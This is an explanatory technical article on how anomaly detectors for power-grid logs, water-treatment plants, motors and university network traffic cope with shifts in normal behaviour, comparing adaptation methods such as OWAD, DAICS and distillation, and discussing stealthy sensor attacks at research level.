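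### False alarms in weeks 1, 9 and 18

Han and colleagues trained a separate DeepLog for each computer and had an analyst judge its alarms. They report results for three computers and say that each of the others behaved like one of these. The last column gives the result for week 18 after they adapted the detector in week 9.

| Computer | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, detector unchanged | Week 18, detector adapted in week 9 |
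|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not adapted |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The regime shift occurred on Computer C, which received a system update in about week 9. Nine weeks later, the unchanged detector was still raising just as many false alarms, like the fixed threshold in the failed-login example. At 3,071 false alarms in a week, staff would face about 440 a day from a single computer.

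Computer B changed more gradually. It ran a business platform, and both its number of users and their use of a file-transfer service changed dramatically. Some of the extra false alarms may have come from a larger number of log entries, as with California's benefit claims. The paper doesn't give the number of entries per computer, so readers can't calculate the false alarm rate. But the adapted detector raised only 154 false alarms in week 18, compared with 1,678 for the unchanged one, so the outdated baseline caused most of the unchanged detector's false alarms.

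The causes are a little less certain than the paper suggests. In later slides, Han and colleagues identify the company as State Grid Shanghai and attribute alarms to a fault in the file-transfer service, caused by a system update and restart in January 2022. Week 9 fell in mid-December, so an update in January can't explain that week's alarms. The slides may describe a second incident, or one of the dates may be wrong. Staff also caused some false alarms by starting legitimate services and forgetting to close them.

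### How OWAD adapts the detector

Han and colleagues adapted the detectors with their own method, OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection). It compares old entries that people have confirmed as normal with a batch of new ones.

The first step is to calibrate the scores. A detector's raw scores may nearly all lie between 0.9 and 1, which makes a change in them hard to see. OWAD replaces each score with a number that has a definite meaning:

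C(*s*) = the share of normal entries that would set off an alarm if the threshold were *s*

In an example from the slides, calibration changes the scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The order stays the same, so calibration by itself doesn't make the detector better or worse. It spreads the old scores evenly between 0 and 1, so a new batch bunched at one end stands out.

OWAD next tests whether the distribution of scores has changed. It sorts the old and new scores into five-bin histograms and measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then it pools all the scores and, 1,000 times, shuffles them, splits them into two groups and recalculates the gap. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one, and a value below 0.05 counts as a shift.

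The p-value was 0.000 for B and C in both weeks. It was 0.999 for A in week 9 and 0.257 in week 18, so the test detected no change in A, although A's false alarms had risen more than fivefold. The test covers the whole distribution, and a few dozen extra alarms hardly affect the result when a computer writes tens of thousands of entries a week. The test can therefore miss a change that the people answering the alarms would notice.

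Han and colleagues ran the test every nine weeks because the grid's computers were fairly stable, and they recommend also running it after suspicious events, such as a system update. Detection can be much faster. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a software update changed how heavily a parking service used its processors, and the system reported a shift about ten minutes later. It would have reported the shift sooner if it hadn't waited for three drift detectors to agree.

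A low p-value doesn't reveal whether the change is harmless, so a person has to look at some of the new entries. OWAD's third step keeps that number small. It gives every old and new entry a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that minimise

L_acc + λ₁L_lab + λ₂L_det

L_acc is the gap between the new distribution and the one that the kept entries reproduce. L_lab grows when OWAD keeps new entries, which someone must label, or drops old ones, which are already labelled. L_det is meant to push each weight towards 0 or 1, so that each entry is clearly kept or dropped, and the λs set the balance between the terms. A person then checks the chosen new entries and throws out any anomalies. The dropped old entries are also useful because they show what has stopped being normal. Oddly, the paper reports the labelling effort only for computer A, which needed no adaptation. An operator took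 half an hour to label about 200 entries for it.

The last step updates the neural network. If engineers simply train it further on new entries, it may lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. OWAD adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L′ = L + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a network parameter's value before the update and θᵢ* is its value afterwards. Ωᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affects the network's output on old entries, giving little weight to entries that OWAD dropped. Parameters important to behaviour that is still normal therefore stay close to their old values, while the others can change freely.

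Adapting the detectors in week 9 cut the false alarms in week 18 by 91% on B and 97% on C, though neither count returned to its week 1 level. More importantly, the company had no list of real attacks or faults to test against, so Han and colleagues could count false alarms but not misses, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored better than the adapted ones.

The OWAD paper also leaves robustness to attackers and to wrong labels for later work. Both matter during a flood of alarms, when an analyst is judging hundreds of unfamiliar entries. If OWAD selects an intruder's entries for review and the analyst approves them, it will train the detector to treat them as normal.

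### Fewer false alarms can mean more misses

Han and colleagues counted DeepLog's misses on public logs from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The logs cover 214 days, during which the order of messages changed and some message types appeared or vanished. According to *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), they contain 4.7 million entries, of which 7.34% are anomalies, identified by the system's alert tags. A miss here is an alert message that DeepLog accepted as normal, which is not the same as an undetected intruder.

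The researchers trained DeepLog on the earliest logs. In the first test on later logs, they used half of the new data to adapt the detector and the other half to test it. Each method could obtain labels for up to 30% of the first half. Besides OWAD, they tried ordinary retraining on old and new entries together, and Unlearn, an earlier method for updating an anomaly detector step by step. They also tried Transcendent, which was designed to reject doubtful predictions, and used it to pick entries for labelling and retraining. The F-score combines precision and the share of anomalies caught, and a perfect score is 1.

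| Method | False alarms | Misses | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 |
| Retraining | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 |
| Unlearn | 3,350 | 105 | 0.68 |
| Transcendent | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 |

Transcendent removed 896 false alarms but added 417 misses. Going by the F-scores, the test data held about 3,800 anomalies, so the miss rate rose from about 3.6% to 14.5%, even though the F-score improved. If the researchers had counted only false alarms, as they had to on the grid, Transcendent and OWAD would have looked almost equally good.

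Retraining had the same trade-off on a smaller scale, and Unlearn had the opposite one. Adaptation probably causes the extra misses by widening what the detector accepts. When the network learns that some odd-looking sequences are harmless, it may also assign higher probability to similar sequences that are harmful.

OWAD was the only method that reduced both kinds of error, so reducing one does not have to increase the other. But OWAD's designers ran the comparison, and they had to modify Transcendent heavily because it was made for classifiers that learn from labelled examples of both classes. They acknowledge that other configurations of Transcendent might do better. OWAD's advantage also faded. At the third test, the detector that OWAD had adapted at the first raised 2,519 false alarms, far fewer than the unchanged detector's 6,585, but about half of the adapted detector's alarms were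 false. When the researchers waited until the second test to adapt the detector, its F-score at the third was below 0.45, compared with about 0.65 when they adapted it at the first.

Du and colleagues had earlier reported a much better result on the same supercomputer logs. They trained DeepLog on the first 1% of the normal entries and updated it after every false alarm. The false alarm rate fell from 40.1% to 1.7%, and DeepLog still caught every anomaly. However, they assumed that a user would check every alarm and never make a mistake. At the reported rates, the user would have had to check about 420,000 alarms, or around 2,000 a day for seven months.

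### Tests that include attacks

*CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of what the grid test lacked. The researchers recorded normal activity and replayed known attacks on cloud software, then changed the software. They trained DeepLog on activity from version 6.2 of WordPress, a program for running websites, and tested it on the older version 4.8. Its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.59, while the share of attacks it caught fell only from 93% to 92%. The test had 200 attack recordings and only about 150 harmless ones, so precision would be far lower on a real system, where attacks are rare.

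If the grid's detectors behaved similarly, the unchanged DeepLog on computer C could still have flagged an attack in week 9, but the analyst would have had to find that alarm among 3,071 false ones. Other detectors lose more of their ability to catch attacks. Yu and colleagues also tested an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal logs and flags those it reconstructs badly. When they replaced the software that isolates programs from one another on the server, the autoencoder's miss rate rose from 11% to 32%.

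Adaptation improved detection in some of the tests and worsened it in others. A variant of the autoencoder had an F-score of 0.93 on a different application without any retraining. Retraining it on a tenth of the new logs, picked by one selection method, lowered the score to 0.57, while retraining on half of them raised it to 0.99. An operator who retrains a detector on a small sample labelled in the first days after an update could therefore make it worse.

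Adaptation can reduce a detector's total misses and still make it miss alerts it used to catch. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) studied a classifier that decides which security alerts should reach an analyst. On one stream of network alerts, adaptation raised the share of important alerts it caught from 36% to 40%. The adapted classifier caught 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but it missed around 2,300 that the original had caught, or 40% of the original's catches. False alarms rose by 151%. After such an update, a security team could stop seeing a particular kind of alert that it had relied on the classifier to catch.

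Ndichu and Ozawa also tried a safeguard that rejects any update that adds false alarms or misses on a set of labelled cases. On a second stream, it cut false alarms from 522 to 471 but lost two of the original detections. On the network alerts, it used 3,550 labels and changed none of the original classifier's decisions.

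## Water treatment plants and motors: attacks that resemble ordinary transitions

The grid company had no list of real attacks, so Han and colleagues could not count the attacks that DeepLog missed there. Researchers who study industrial plants avoid this problem by attacking a plant of their own. Much of their work uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its records contain labelled attacks and a large change in harmless behaviour.

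### The plant and its eleven days of data

SWaT filters about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, which Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. Water enters a tank, receives chemicals, passes through fine membranes, flows past ultraviolet lamps that remove chlorine, and goes through reverse osmosis. The last stage stores it for distribution. In December 2015 the team ran the plant day and night for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors, pumps and valves once a second. For seven days they left it alone, and in the last four they launched 36 attacks. Many of these falsified sensor readings on their way to the controllers, for instance to make a tank overflow. (The university's security centre, iTrust, counts 41 attacks in the same data.)

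Researchers usually train a detector on the seven days without attacks and test it on the other four. The training data include a start-up, because the team first emptied every tank, and the tanks then took five to six hours to fill. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the original recording began with 30 minutes of draining, but a later version of the data leaves this out as "part of the maintenance outside normal operations". A detector trained on the later version would have no example of this routine job.

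### Harmless readings changed between training and testing

*A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) checked whether each sensor behaved the same way in the two periods when no attack was under way. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A score of 0.2 could mean that 30% of the training readings fall below a certain water level but 50% of the test readings do. A sensor passed if its score was below 0.2 and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors passed, compared with 69 of 84 at WADI, a related testbed for water distribution.

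A tank fills or empties depending on which pumps are running, so the two periods might differ only because the pumps ran for different amounts of time. To check this, Turrin and colleagues compared readings from moments when all the pumps and valves were in the same positions. None of the 25 sensors had matching readings across the two periods. Some of these combinations were brief, which may have distorted the averages, but the result suggests that adding pump states to a detector's inputs would not be enough to account for the difference.

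Some of the changes are easy to identify. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes a conductivity sensor that ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training and from 168 to 267 in testing. It also describes a backup pump that stayed in one state throughout training but entered another during harmless operation.

Other changes may be after-effects of the attacks. In one attack, Goh and colleagues falsified a tank's level reading for 12 minutes, and the data took nearly two hours to settle. Turrin and colleagues warn that the plant remains unstable long after an attack, when its behaviour is already labelled normal. SWaT therefore isn't a clean example of a legitimate regime shift. If a detector raises an alarm an hour after an attack, researchers count the alarm as false, but an operator would probably want to know that the plant had not recovered.

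### Detector scores with old and updated baselines

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured how the change affects five detectors, each of which predicts or reconstructs the plant's behaviour or checks it against learned rules. They scored each detector's errors by their distance from the usual mean, allowing for how much the errors normally vary and how they vary together. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, so about 1% of harmless test records should have exceeded it. For four of the detectors, 78% to 80% did. For the fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, 1.3% did.

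Three of the four failing detectors still ranked attacks above harmless records fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.85. Their main problem, as in the failed-login example, was an outdated threshold. The fourth, TranAD, ranked attacks and harmless records worse than random guessing would.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the fixed baseline with one based on a 12-hour sliding window, which they updated every hour except when alarms were unusually frequent.

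| Detector on SWaT | AUROC, fixed baseline | AUROC, updated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TranAD | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| NSIBF | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GeCo | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Only FuSAGNet improved. GeCo, which needed an update least, ended up barely better than guessing. Pausing the updates did not always keep attacks out of the baseline. Abdelaty and colleagues say the longest attack in the data lasted nine hours, long enough to fill three-quarters of a 12-hour window.

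Updating selectively worked better. Across the five detectors on three testbeds, the average AUROC was 0.75 without updates, 0.76 with updates everywhere, and 0.81 with updates only to baselines under which the typical score was more than ten times its expected level. This rule needs no attack labels, but it needs the whole recording, so a plant operator could not have applied it in this form in real time. A long attack can also raise the typical score.

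A more gradual method helped on SWaT. *When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2023) subtracted a running average from the readings and kept training a simple autoencoder during the test on records the autoencoder classified as normal. The AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.892 and the F-score from 0.765 to 0.784. The continued training alone raised the AUROC to 0.888.

When the network selects its own training records, it excludes the attacks it detects but still trains on those it misses. The running average includes every record, so a long attack can shift it too. Kim and colleagues assume that most test records are harmless, which is reasonable for SWaT as a whole but may not hold during a nine-hour attack.

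The effect of a change also depends on the detector. In *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise, drift and sensor failures to plant data, with thresholds fixed beforehand. On SWaT, noise reduced one detector's F-score from 0.804 to 0.677 but another's only from 0.762 to 0.756. None of the 14 detectors was best under all conditions.

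### DAICS and the technician who corrects it

DAICS, Abdelaty and colleagues' detector, uses a technician's judgement to decide what is harmless. A neural network predicts the sensor readings from earlier data, and DAICS raises an alarm when the prediction error stays above a threshold for 30 seconds. The threshold adjusts to recent errors. DAICS also lists every combination of pump and valve positions in the training data (146 for SWaT) and raises an alarm at any other combination.

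When a technician marks an alarm as false, DAICS updates whichever part raised it. It either adds the new combination to the list or trains part of the network further on a small batch of records that includes the false alarm. This training takes about 0.4 seconds.

On SWaT, these updates cut DAICS's false alarms from 1,251 to 645 and raised its F-score from 0.78 to 0.89. With the updates, DAICS detected 33 of the 36 attacks. On WADI, false alarms fell from 684 to 226.

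The 645 false alarms would still require a technician to step in 6.6 times an hour. DAICS has a precision of 92% on SWaT, but this is calculated for each second separately, so a long attack adds thousands of correct detections. If each detected attack is counted as one true alarm, only about 5% of the alarms were true. Precision on the SWaT test is also higher than it would be in practice, because attacks take up 12% of the test period, according to Zhevnenko and colleagues.

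Abdelaty and colleagues reduced the workload by reporting only alarms that lasted a minimum time. A five-second minimum cut interventions to about two an hour without losing any attacks. A 20-second minimum cut them to about one an hour, but DAICS then caught only 28 attacks.

The researchers assume only that the technician can recognise false alarms caused by changes in normal operation, such as new equipment or a device known to be faulty. The technician doesn't need to understand neural networks or choose a threshold. The assumption is reasonable when the technician knows that somebody has just replaced a valve, because that knowledge comes from outside the sensor data. It is less reasonable when an attacker has falsified the readings that the technician uses to judge the alarm.

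As with OWAD, a wrong approval would train the detector to accept an attack. A technician who finds that 19 alarms in 20 are false may start approving them out of habit. The experiment apparently used the dataset's correct labels in place of a technician, so it doesn't show how wrong approvals would affect the detector.

### Start-ups raise the alarm limits

Even a plant whose equipment never changes has transients, the short-lived behaviour of a machine or process as it moves from one steady condition to another, such as during a start-up, a shutdown or a change of setpoint (the value that a controller tries to maintain). Transients are harmless but can look very different from steady running. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) similarly notes that in factories that make several products, a detector without information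 about the current product may treat a legitimate changeover as an anomaly.

The simplest way to avoid these false alarms is to set the threshold above the largest harmless transient, but this makes the detector less sensitive. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of sensitivity in an experiment with a small electric motor. The motor normally ran at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and its measured speed varied with a standard deviation of only 0.56 rpm. During start-up, it briefly overshot to about 1,507 rpm.

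The researchers used CUSUM and a detector called PASAD, which learns the usual pattern in the last 500 speed readings and scores departures from it. They set each threshold at the highest score in the training data.

| Detector | Threshold with the start-up in the training data | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 339.7 | about 2.2 |
| CUSUM | 317.1 | about 5 |

A harmless overshoot of 7 rpm thus made PASAD's threshold about 150 times as high and CUSUM's about 60 times as high. The higher thresholds applied all the time, including the long periods when the motor ran steadily.

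Engineers can use a lower threshold for steady running if they treat start-ups separately. Switching the detector off during start-ups leaves the motor unmonitored after each restart. Using two thresholds instead requires a reliable signal that the motor is restarting, and an attacker might be able to imitate that signal.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

A high threshold gives an attacker more room to act without raising alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two ways to avoid alarms. Here *z* is the anomaly score, *τ* is the threshold and *f* is the detector's usual false alarm rate.

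- In a zero-alarm attack, *z* ≤ *τ* at every moment, so the detector never raises an alarm.
- In a hidden attack, the probability that *z* > *τ* equals *f*, so alarms are as frequent as they were before the attack.

A hidden attack is useful to an attacker because a complete absence of alarms can be suspicious. A detector that checks a plant every 30 seconds with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises about three false alarms a day, and staff might notice if they stopped. Bonczek and Bezzo's false speed readings were a hidden attack, since they left CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. The definition of a hidden attack also limits how often the score exceeds the threshold but not by how much, so a hidden attack can push the plant further from its proper state than a zero-alarm attack can.

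Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant and the detector perfectly and can read and change every sensor signal. They compare this approach to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. Few real attackers would have this much knowledge and access, so the results describe a worst case.

Mattos and colleagues tested a more limited attacker, who controlled the messages between one motor and its controller. The attacker tried to raise the speed from 1,500 to 1,800 rpm while the controller still received readings close to 1,500. When the speed changed by 300 rpm at once, the attack was obvious in all ten trials. PASAD's peak score averaged 4.2 times its threshold and CUSUM's 2.5 times. With steps of 25 rpm or less, neither detector raised an alarm in any trial. At 50 rpm, CUSUM raised an alarm in three of six trials and PASAD in none.

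The undetected steps left traces no larger than the motor's start-up overshoot, so thresholds high enough to ignore the overshoot also missed the steps. A threshold suited to steady running would probably have changed the result. The highest PASAD score for 5 rpm steps, the smallest tested, was 11, far below the threshold of 339.7 but five times the 2.2 that would have applied without the start-up.

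Several conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had an accurate model of the motor. When they tested an attacker who had to learn about a steadily running motor from scratch, the detectors caught the first attempt in all five runs. The detectors received only the reported speed and didn't compare it with the commanded speed. A separate speed sensor that the attacker couldn't reach would presumably have exposed the change. The experiment used one motor at one normal speed. The researchers calculated the falsified readings afterwards from recordings, so the test left out network delays.

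The attack also took place during steady running, so the experiment shows that allowing for start-ups can hide an attack at other times. It does not show how well an attack during a start-up would be hidden.

### Imitating an operator on a real test facility

Detectors can catch some attacks that resemble normal operation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to recordings from a sodium test loop with 143 data channels. One disturbance imitated an operator making small, infrequent setpoint changes. With a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the best of four classical statistical detectors flagged all of the altered records, while the better of two neural networks flagged 12%. Another disturbance replaced live readings with old ones, and no detector family caught any of it. Replayed readings are real data from normal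 operation, so a detector that uses only the readings has little evidence of an attack.

The detectors' success against the imitated operator may depend on how rarely the facility changed its operating state. Of the 2,796 segments in its record, 96.4% were steady running and none was a start-up or shutdown, so there were few genuine setpoint changes to confuse with the false ones. Blakely expects neural networks to do better than the classical methods at a plant that is often in transition, because they can learn a different model of normal behaviour for each condition, but the recordings cannot be used to test this. The detectors were also trained on data from the same period as the test data, so they were not tested on a new kind of normal behaviour.

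### What attacks on real plants add

There is much less evidence from actual attacks. Abdelaty and colleagues mention the 2015 attack on three Ukrainian power distributors, which left thousands of customers without electricity, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by repeatedly changing their speed. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders* adds a 2014 attack that damaged a furnace at a German steel mill and the 2017 Triton malware, which breached safety controllers at a petrochemical plant.

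Of these attacks, Stuxnet most resembles the motor experiment, since both involve unauthorised changes to the speed of a rotating machine. Hashemi and colleagues cite it as an attack designed to go undetected, but hiding an attack is different from waiting until the plant's behaviour is already unusual. These brief accounts do not show whether any of the attackers chose a start-up, a maintenance period or a time when the grid was under strain.

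## Ten years of network traffic at Kyoto University

The Kyoto 2006+ dataset runs from November 2006 to December 2015, compared with eleven days for the water plant's records and eighteen weeks for the power grid's. Researchers can therefore train a detector on early traffic and test it on traffic from years later. Several detectors worked well until 2013 and then began to rate harmless traffic as more suspicious than attacks.

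### Traffic from machines set up to be attacked

The data come from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. A honeypot is a real or simulated computer that engineers leave open to attack so that they can record what attackers do. It never starts a connection, so almost all the traffic that reaches it is unsolicited and counts as malicious, which is why 89.5% of the records are attacks. Each record describes one connection by 14 main features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent.

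To supply harmless traffic, the dataset's creators set up another machine with a mail server and a DNS service for a single domain (DNS translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses), and labelled its traffic as normal. *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) notes that Kyoto 2006+ includes only a small amount and narrow range of realistic user behaviour. A change to that one machine could therefore look like a change in the behaviour of a whole network.

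But ordinary networks change too. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) compared two successive years of real traffic for 3,541 entities, such as institutions. The number of connections changed significantly for 82.6% of them. Even a small difference can be statistically significant with this much data, but the median Kolmogorov–Smirnov score was 0.25, above the limit of 0.2 that Turrin and colleagues set for the water plant's sensors.

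### Scores in the same, nearby and distant years

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) turned the Kyoto data into a benchmark. They trained eleven anomaly detectors on harmless traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other traffic from the same years, on traffic from the nearby years 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from the distant years 2014 and 2015. The table gives the average AUROC in each group for eight of the detectors.

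| Detector | Same years | Nearby years | Distant years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Internal contrastive learning | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| ECOD | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Local outlier factor checks whether a connection has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have. A small version of the language model BERT predicts hidden features of a connection from the rest. Internal contrastive learning learns which parts of a record belong together, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data.

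Internal contrastive learning's AUROC fell furthest, by 0.62, and the autoencoder's fell by 0.61 to 0.20, the lowest of all. At that score, the autoencoder ranked an attack from the distant years as less anomalous than a harmless connection four times in five. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.80, but an operator would have needed labels from those years to know to do that.

The distances Dragoi and colleagues measured between the years' traffic may explain the reversal. The harmless traffic of 2014 and 2015 was far from the harmless traffic used in training, while the later attacks were quite close to it. A detector with the old baseline would therefore both raise false alarms and miss attacks, and no threshold could fix both problems.

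The decline in the nearby years is less certain, because it depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. To suit BERT, they had sorted three numerical features (the duration and the bytes sent in each direction) into bins. When they used the original numbers, the autoencoder's score for the nearby years rose from 0.44 to 0.87 and ECOD's from 0.45 to 0.70. But in the distant years, the autoencoder still scored only 0.31 and the isolation forest 0.33, while ECOD and COPOD, the two detectors that had held steady on the French card payments, scored about 0.60.

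Training on labelled attacks from the early years did not prevent the collapse either. XGBoost, a supervised detector that works much like LightGBM, scored 0.998 in those years and 0.986 in the three nearby years, but 0.387 in the distant ones.

### The breaks of 2011 and 2014

While testing OWAD, the adaptation method from the power-grid study, Han and colleagues found that the Kyoto traffic changed sharply in 2011 and 2014, and only slowly in between. UDP, a method of sending data without first setting up a connection, made up about 1% of traffic from 2006 to 2010, under 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and over 85% in 2014 and 2015. The dataset also records alert codes from an intrusion detection system. One of these codes first appeared in 2011, in about 15% of the data, and was gone by 2014.

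Dragoi and colleagues point to the share of DNS traffic rising from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. DNS requests usually travel over UDP, so this is probably part of the same change. The different percentages suggest, though, that the two teams counted different sets of records.

The UDP figures also suggest why the second break did more damage. Suppose a detector treats every UDP connection as suspicious. If the figures apply to harmless traffic, its false alarm rate would have been about 1% before 2011, then dropped below 0.2%, and then jumped to over 85% in 2014.

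Nobody seems to know what caused the breaks. The dataset's creators did not explain them, and the published version hides the internet addresses that might help others investigate. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that users joined or left the network, changed their interests or updated their software. That would be natural on a busy campus network, but it is less convincing for honeypots and one machine producing normal traffic. An update to the intrusion detection system may have made the alert code appear and disappear without any change in the traffic.

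### How averages and F-scores hide the failure

Dragoi and colleagues also tested BERT separately on each year's full data. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91 in every year from 2006 to 2013, then fell to 0.24 in 2014 and recovered only to 0.39 in 2015. BERT was therefore good for eight years and worse than chance for two, but its ten-year average of 0.75 suggests a mediocre detector that needs some tuning.

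Annual scores can also hide when performance dropped. The monthly results show that BERT's ability to recognise harmless traffic fell suddenly just before 2014, so the average for the nearby years includes the poor results from the last months of 2013.

Researchers often test detectors by mixing records from the whole period and splitting them at random into training and test data, which avoids the problem. *Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction* (2026) shows how much this can inflate a detector's score. On traffic from internet-connected devices, a decision tree had an F-score (averaged over harmless and attack records) of 86.81% with a random split and 58.04% with a split by time. But 45.6% of the test records in the split by time belonged to types of attack that were absent from training, so new attacks may account for much of the difference.

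The choice of measure also matters, especially when most records are attacks. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) trained several detectors on Kyoto traffic from 2007, adapted them once with data from 2011, and tested them on each year from 2011 to 2014. Their method, NetSight, labels the new data automatically. It had F-scores of 0.95 to 0.96 in the first three test years.

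In 2014 every method did about as well as guessing, including NetSight, OWAD and full retraining on the old and new data. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless connections let through, was between 0.49 and 0.50. Adapting the detectors to the break of 2011 had not prepared them for the break of 2014. This failure was hard to see in the F-scores and ordinary accuracy because attacks made up 85.87% of that year's test data. A detector that flagged every connection would have had an accuracy of 86% and an F-score of 0.92.

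### What distillation achieved

Dragoi and colleagues tried to make BERT more robust by changing how it learned from the training years. They compared three methods:

- Pooled training starts a new model and trains it on all the years so far, mixed together.
- Fine-tuning keeps one model and trains it further on each new year.
- Distillation starts a new model, the "student", for each new year. The student learns from that year's traffic, and a second term in its training loss penalises it for departing from the predictions of the previous year's model, the "teacher".

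Distillation is meant to let the student model learn the new traffic without losing what the teacher model learned. When trained on traffic up to 2010, the distilled model had the best AUROC in every test year.

| Training method | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
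| Distillation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Most of distillation's average gain of about three percentage points comes from 2012, 2013 and 2015. In 2014, the year of the break, distillation raised the score only from 0.21 to 0.23, so the model still ranked most attacks below harmless traffic. None of the models was trained on traffic from after 2010, so although distillation made BERT a little more tolerant of change, it could not give it information about what normal traffic would look like after the break.

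Training on more years of traffic from before the change made detection worse. A distilled model trained on data through 2007 scored 0.44 on the 2014 data, nearly twice as high as the one trained through 2010. The extra years probably fitted the model more closely to a kind of normal traffic that was about to disappear.

### Blind detectors and over-sensitive ones

On the Kyoto data, nearly every detector failed in 2014. Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026), in *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, found a more mixed pattern in three newer datasets: CIC-IoT-2023, Edge-IIoTset and UNSW-NB15. As the traffic changed over time, some detectors went blind to attacks, some became over-sensitive, and others stayed fairly stable. The overall F-score could look fine despite these changes in the detectors.

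The isolation forest was the least stable. On Edge-IIoTset it caught almost no attacks, while an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture model caught nearly all of them in the stretches of traffic that contained attacks. To judge those two detectors, we also need their false alarm rates on harmless traffic, because a detector that flagged everything would also catch every attack.

The three detectors score an observation in quite different ways.

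**An isolation forest** counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an observation from the rest. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a small sample of the training data, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It keeps cutting the pieces until each observation is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An unusual observation tends to end up alone after a few cuts. The usual score is

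*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of cuts over many trees and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 observations. An observation that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only three scores about 0.82.

An autoencoder is trained to compress an observation into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The anomaly score is the error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt features. This error should be large for anything unlike the training data.

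**A Gaussian mixture model** describes normal data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and weight. It gives a high score to an observation to which the clusters assign little probability. With one cluster and one feature, the score rises with the square of the distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations.

In the failed-login example, the new program raised the count on a typical harmless day from 100 to 160, and an attack brought it to 220. In a Gaussian model with one cluster, 160 and 220 are 6 and 12 standard deviations from the old centre, so the attack scores four times as high as the harmless day. Both set off the alarm, but a new threshold could separate them. An autoencoder that still rebuilds every count as about 100 behaves the same way.

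An isolation forest gives the two days the same score. If the highest count in training was 130, every cut lies below 130, so 160 and 220 always fall on the same side. The forest therefore flags both days or neither, depending on the threshold.

An isolation forest is more likely to miss an extreme value in one feature when there are many features. If one feature out of 14 takes an extreme value and the others stay normal, only about one cut in 14 involves the extreme one, because the forest picks features at random, and the score may hardly rise. If the feature never varied in training, the forest has no cuts on it, so its value can't affect the score. In an autoencoder or a Gaussian mixture, by contrast, one huge deviation can dominate the total score, and a Gaussian mixture can be extremely sensitive to a feature that barely varied in training.

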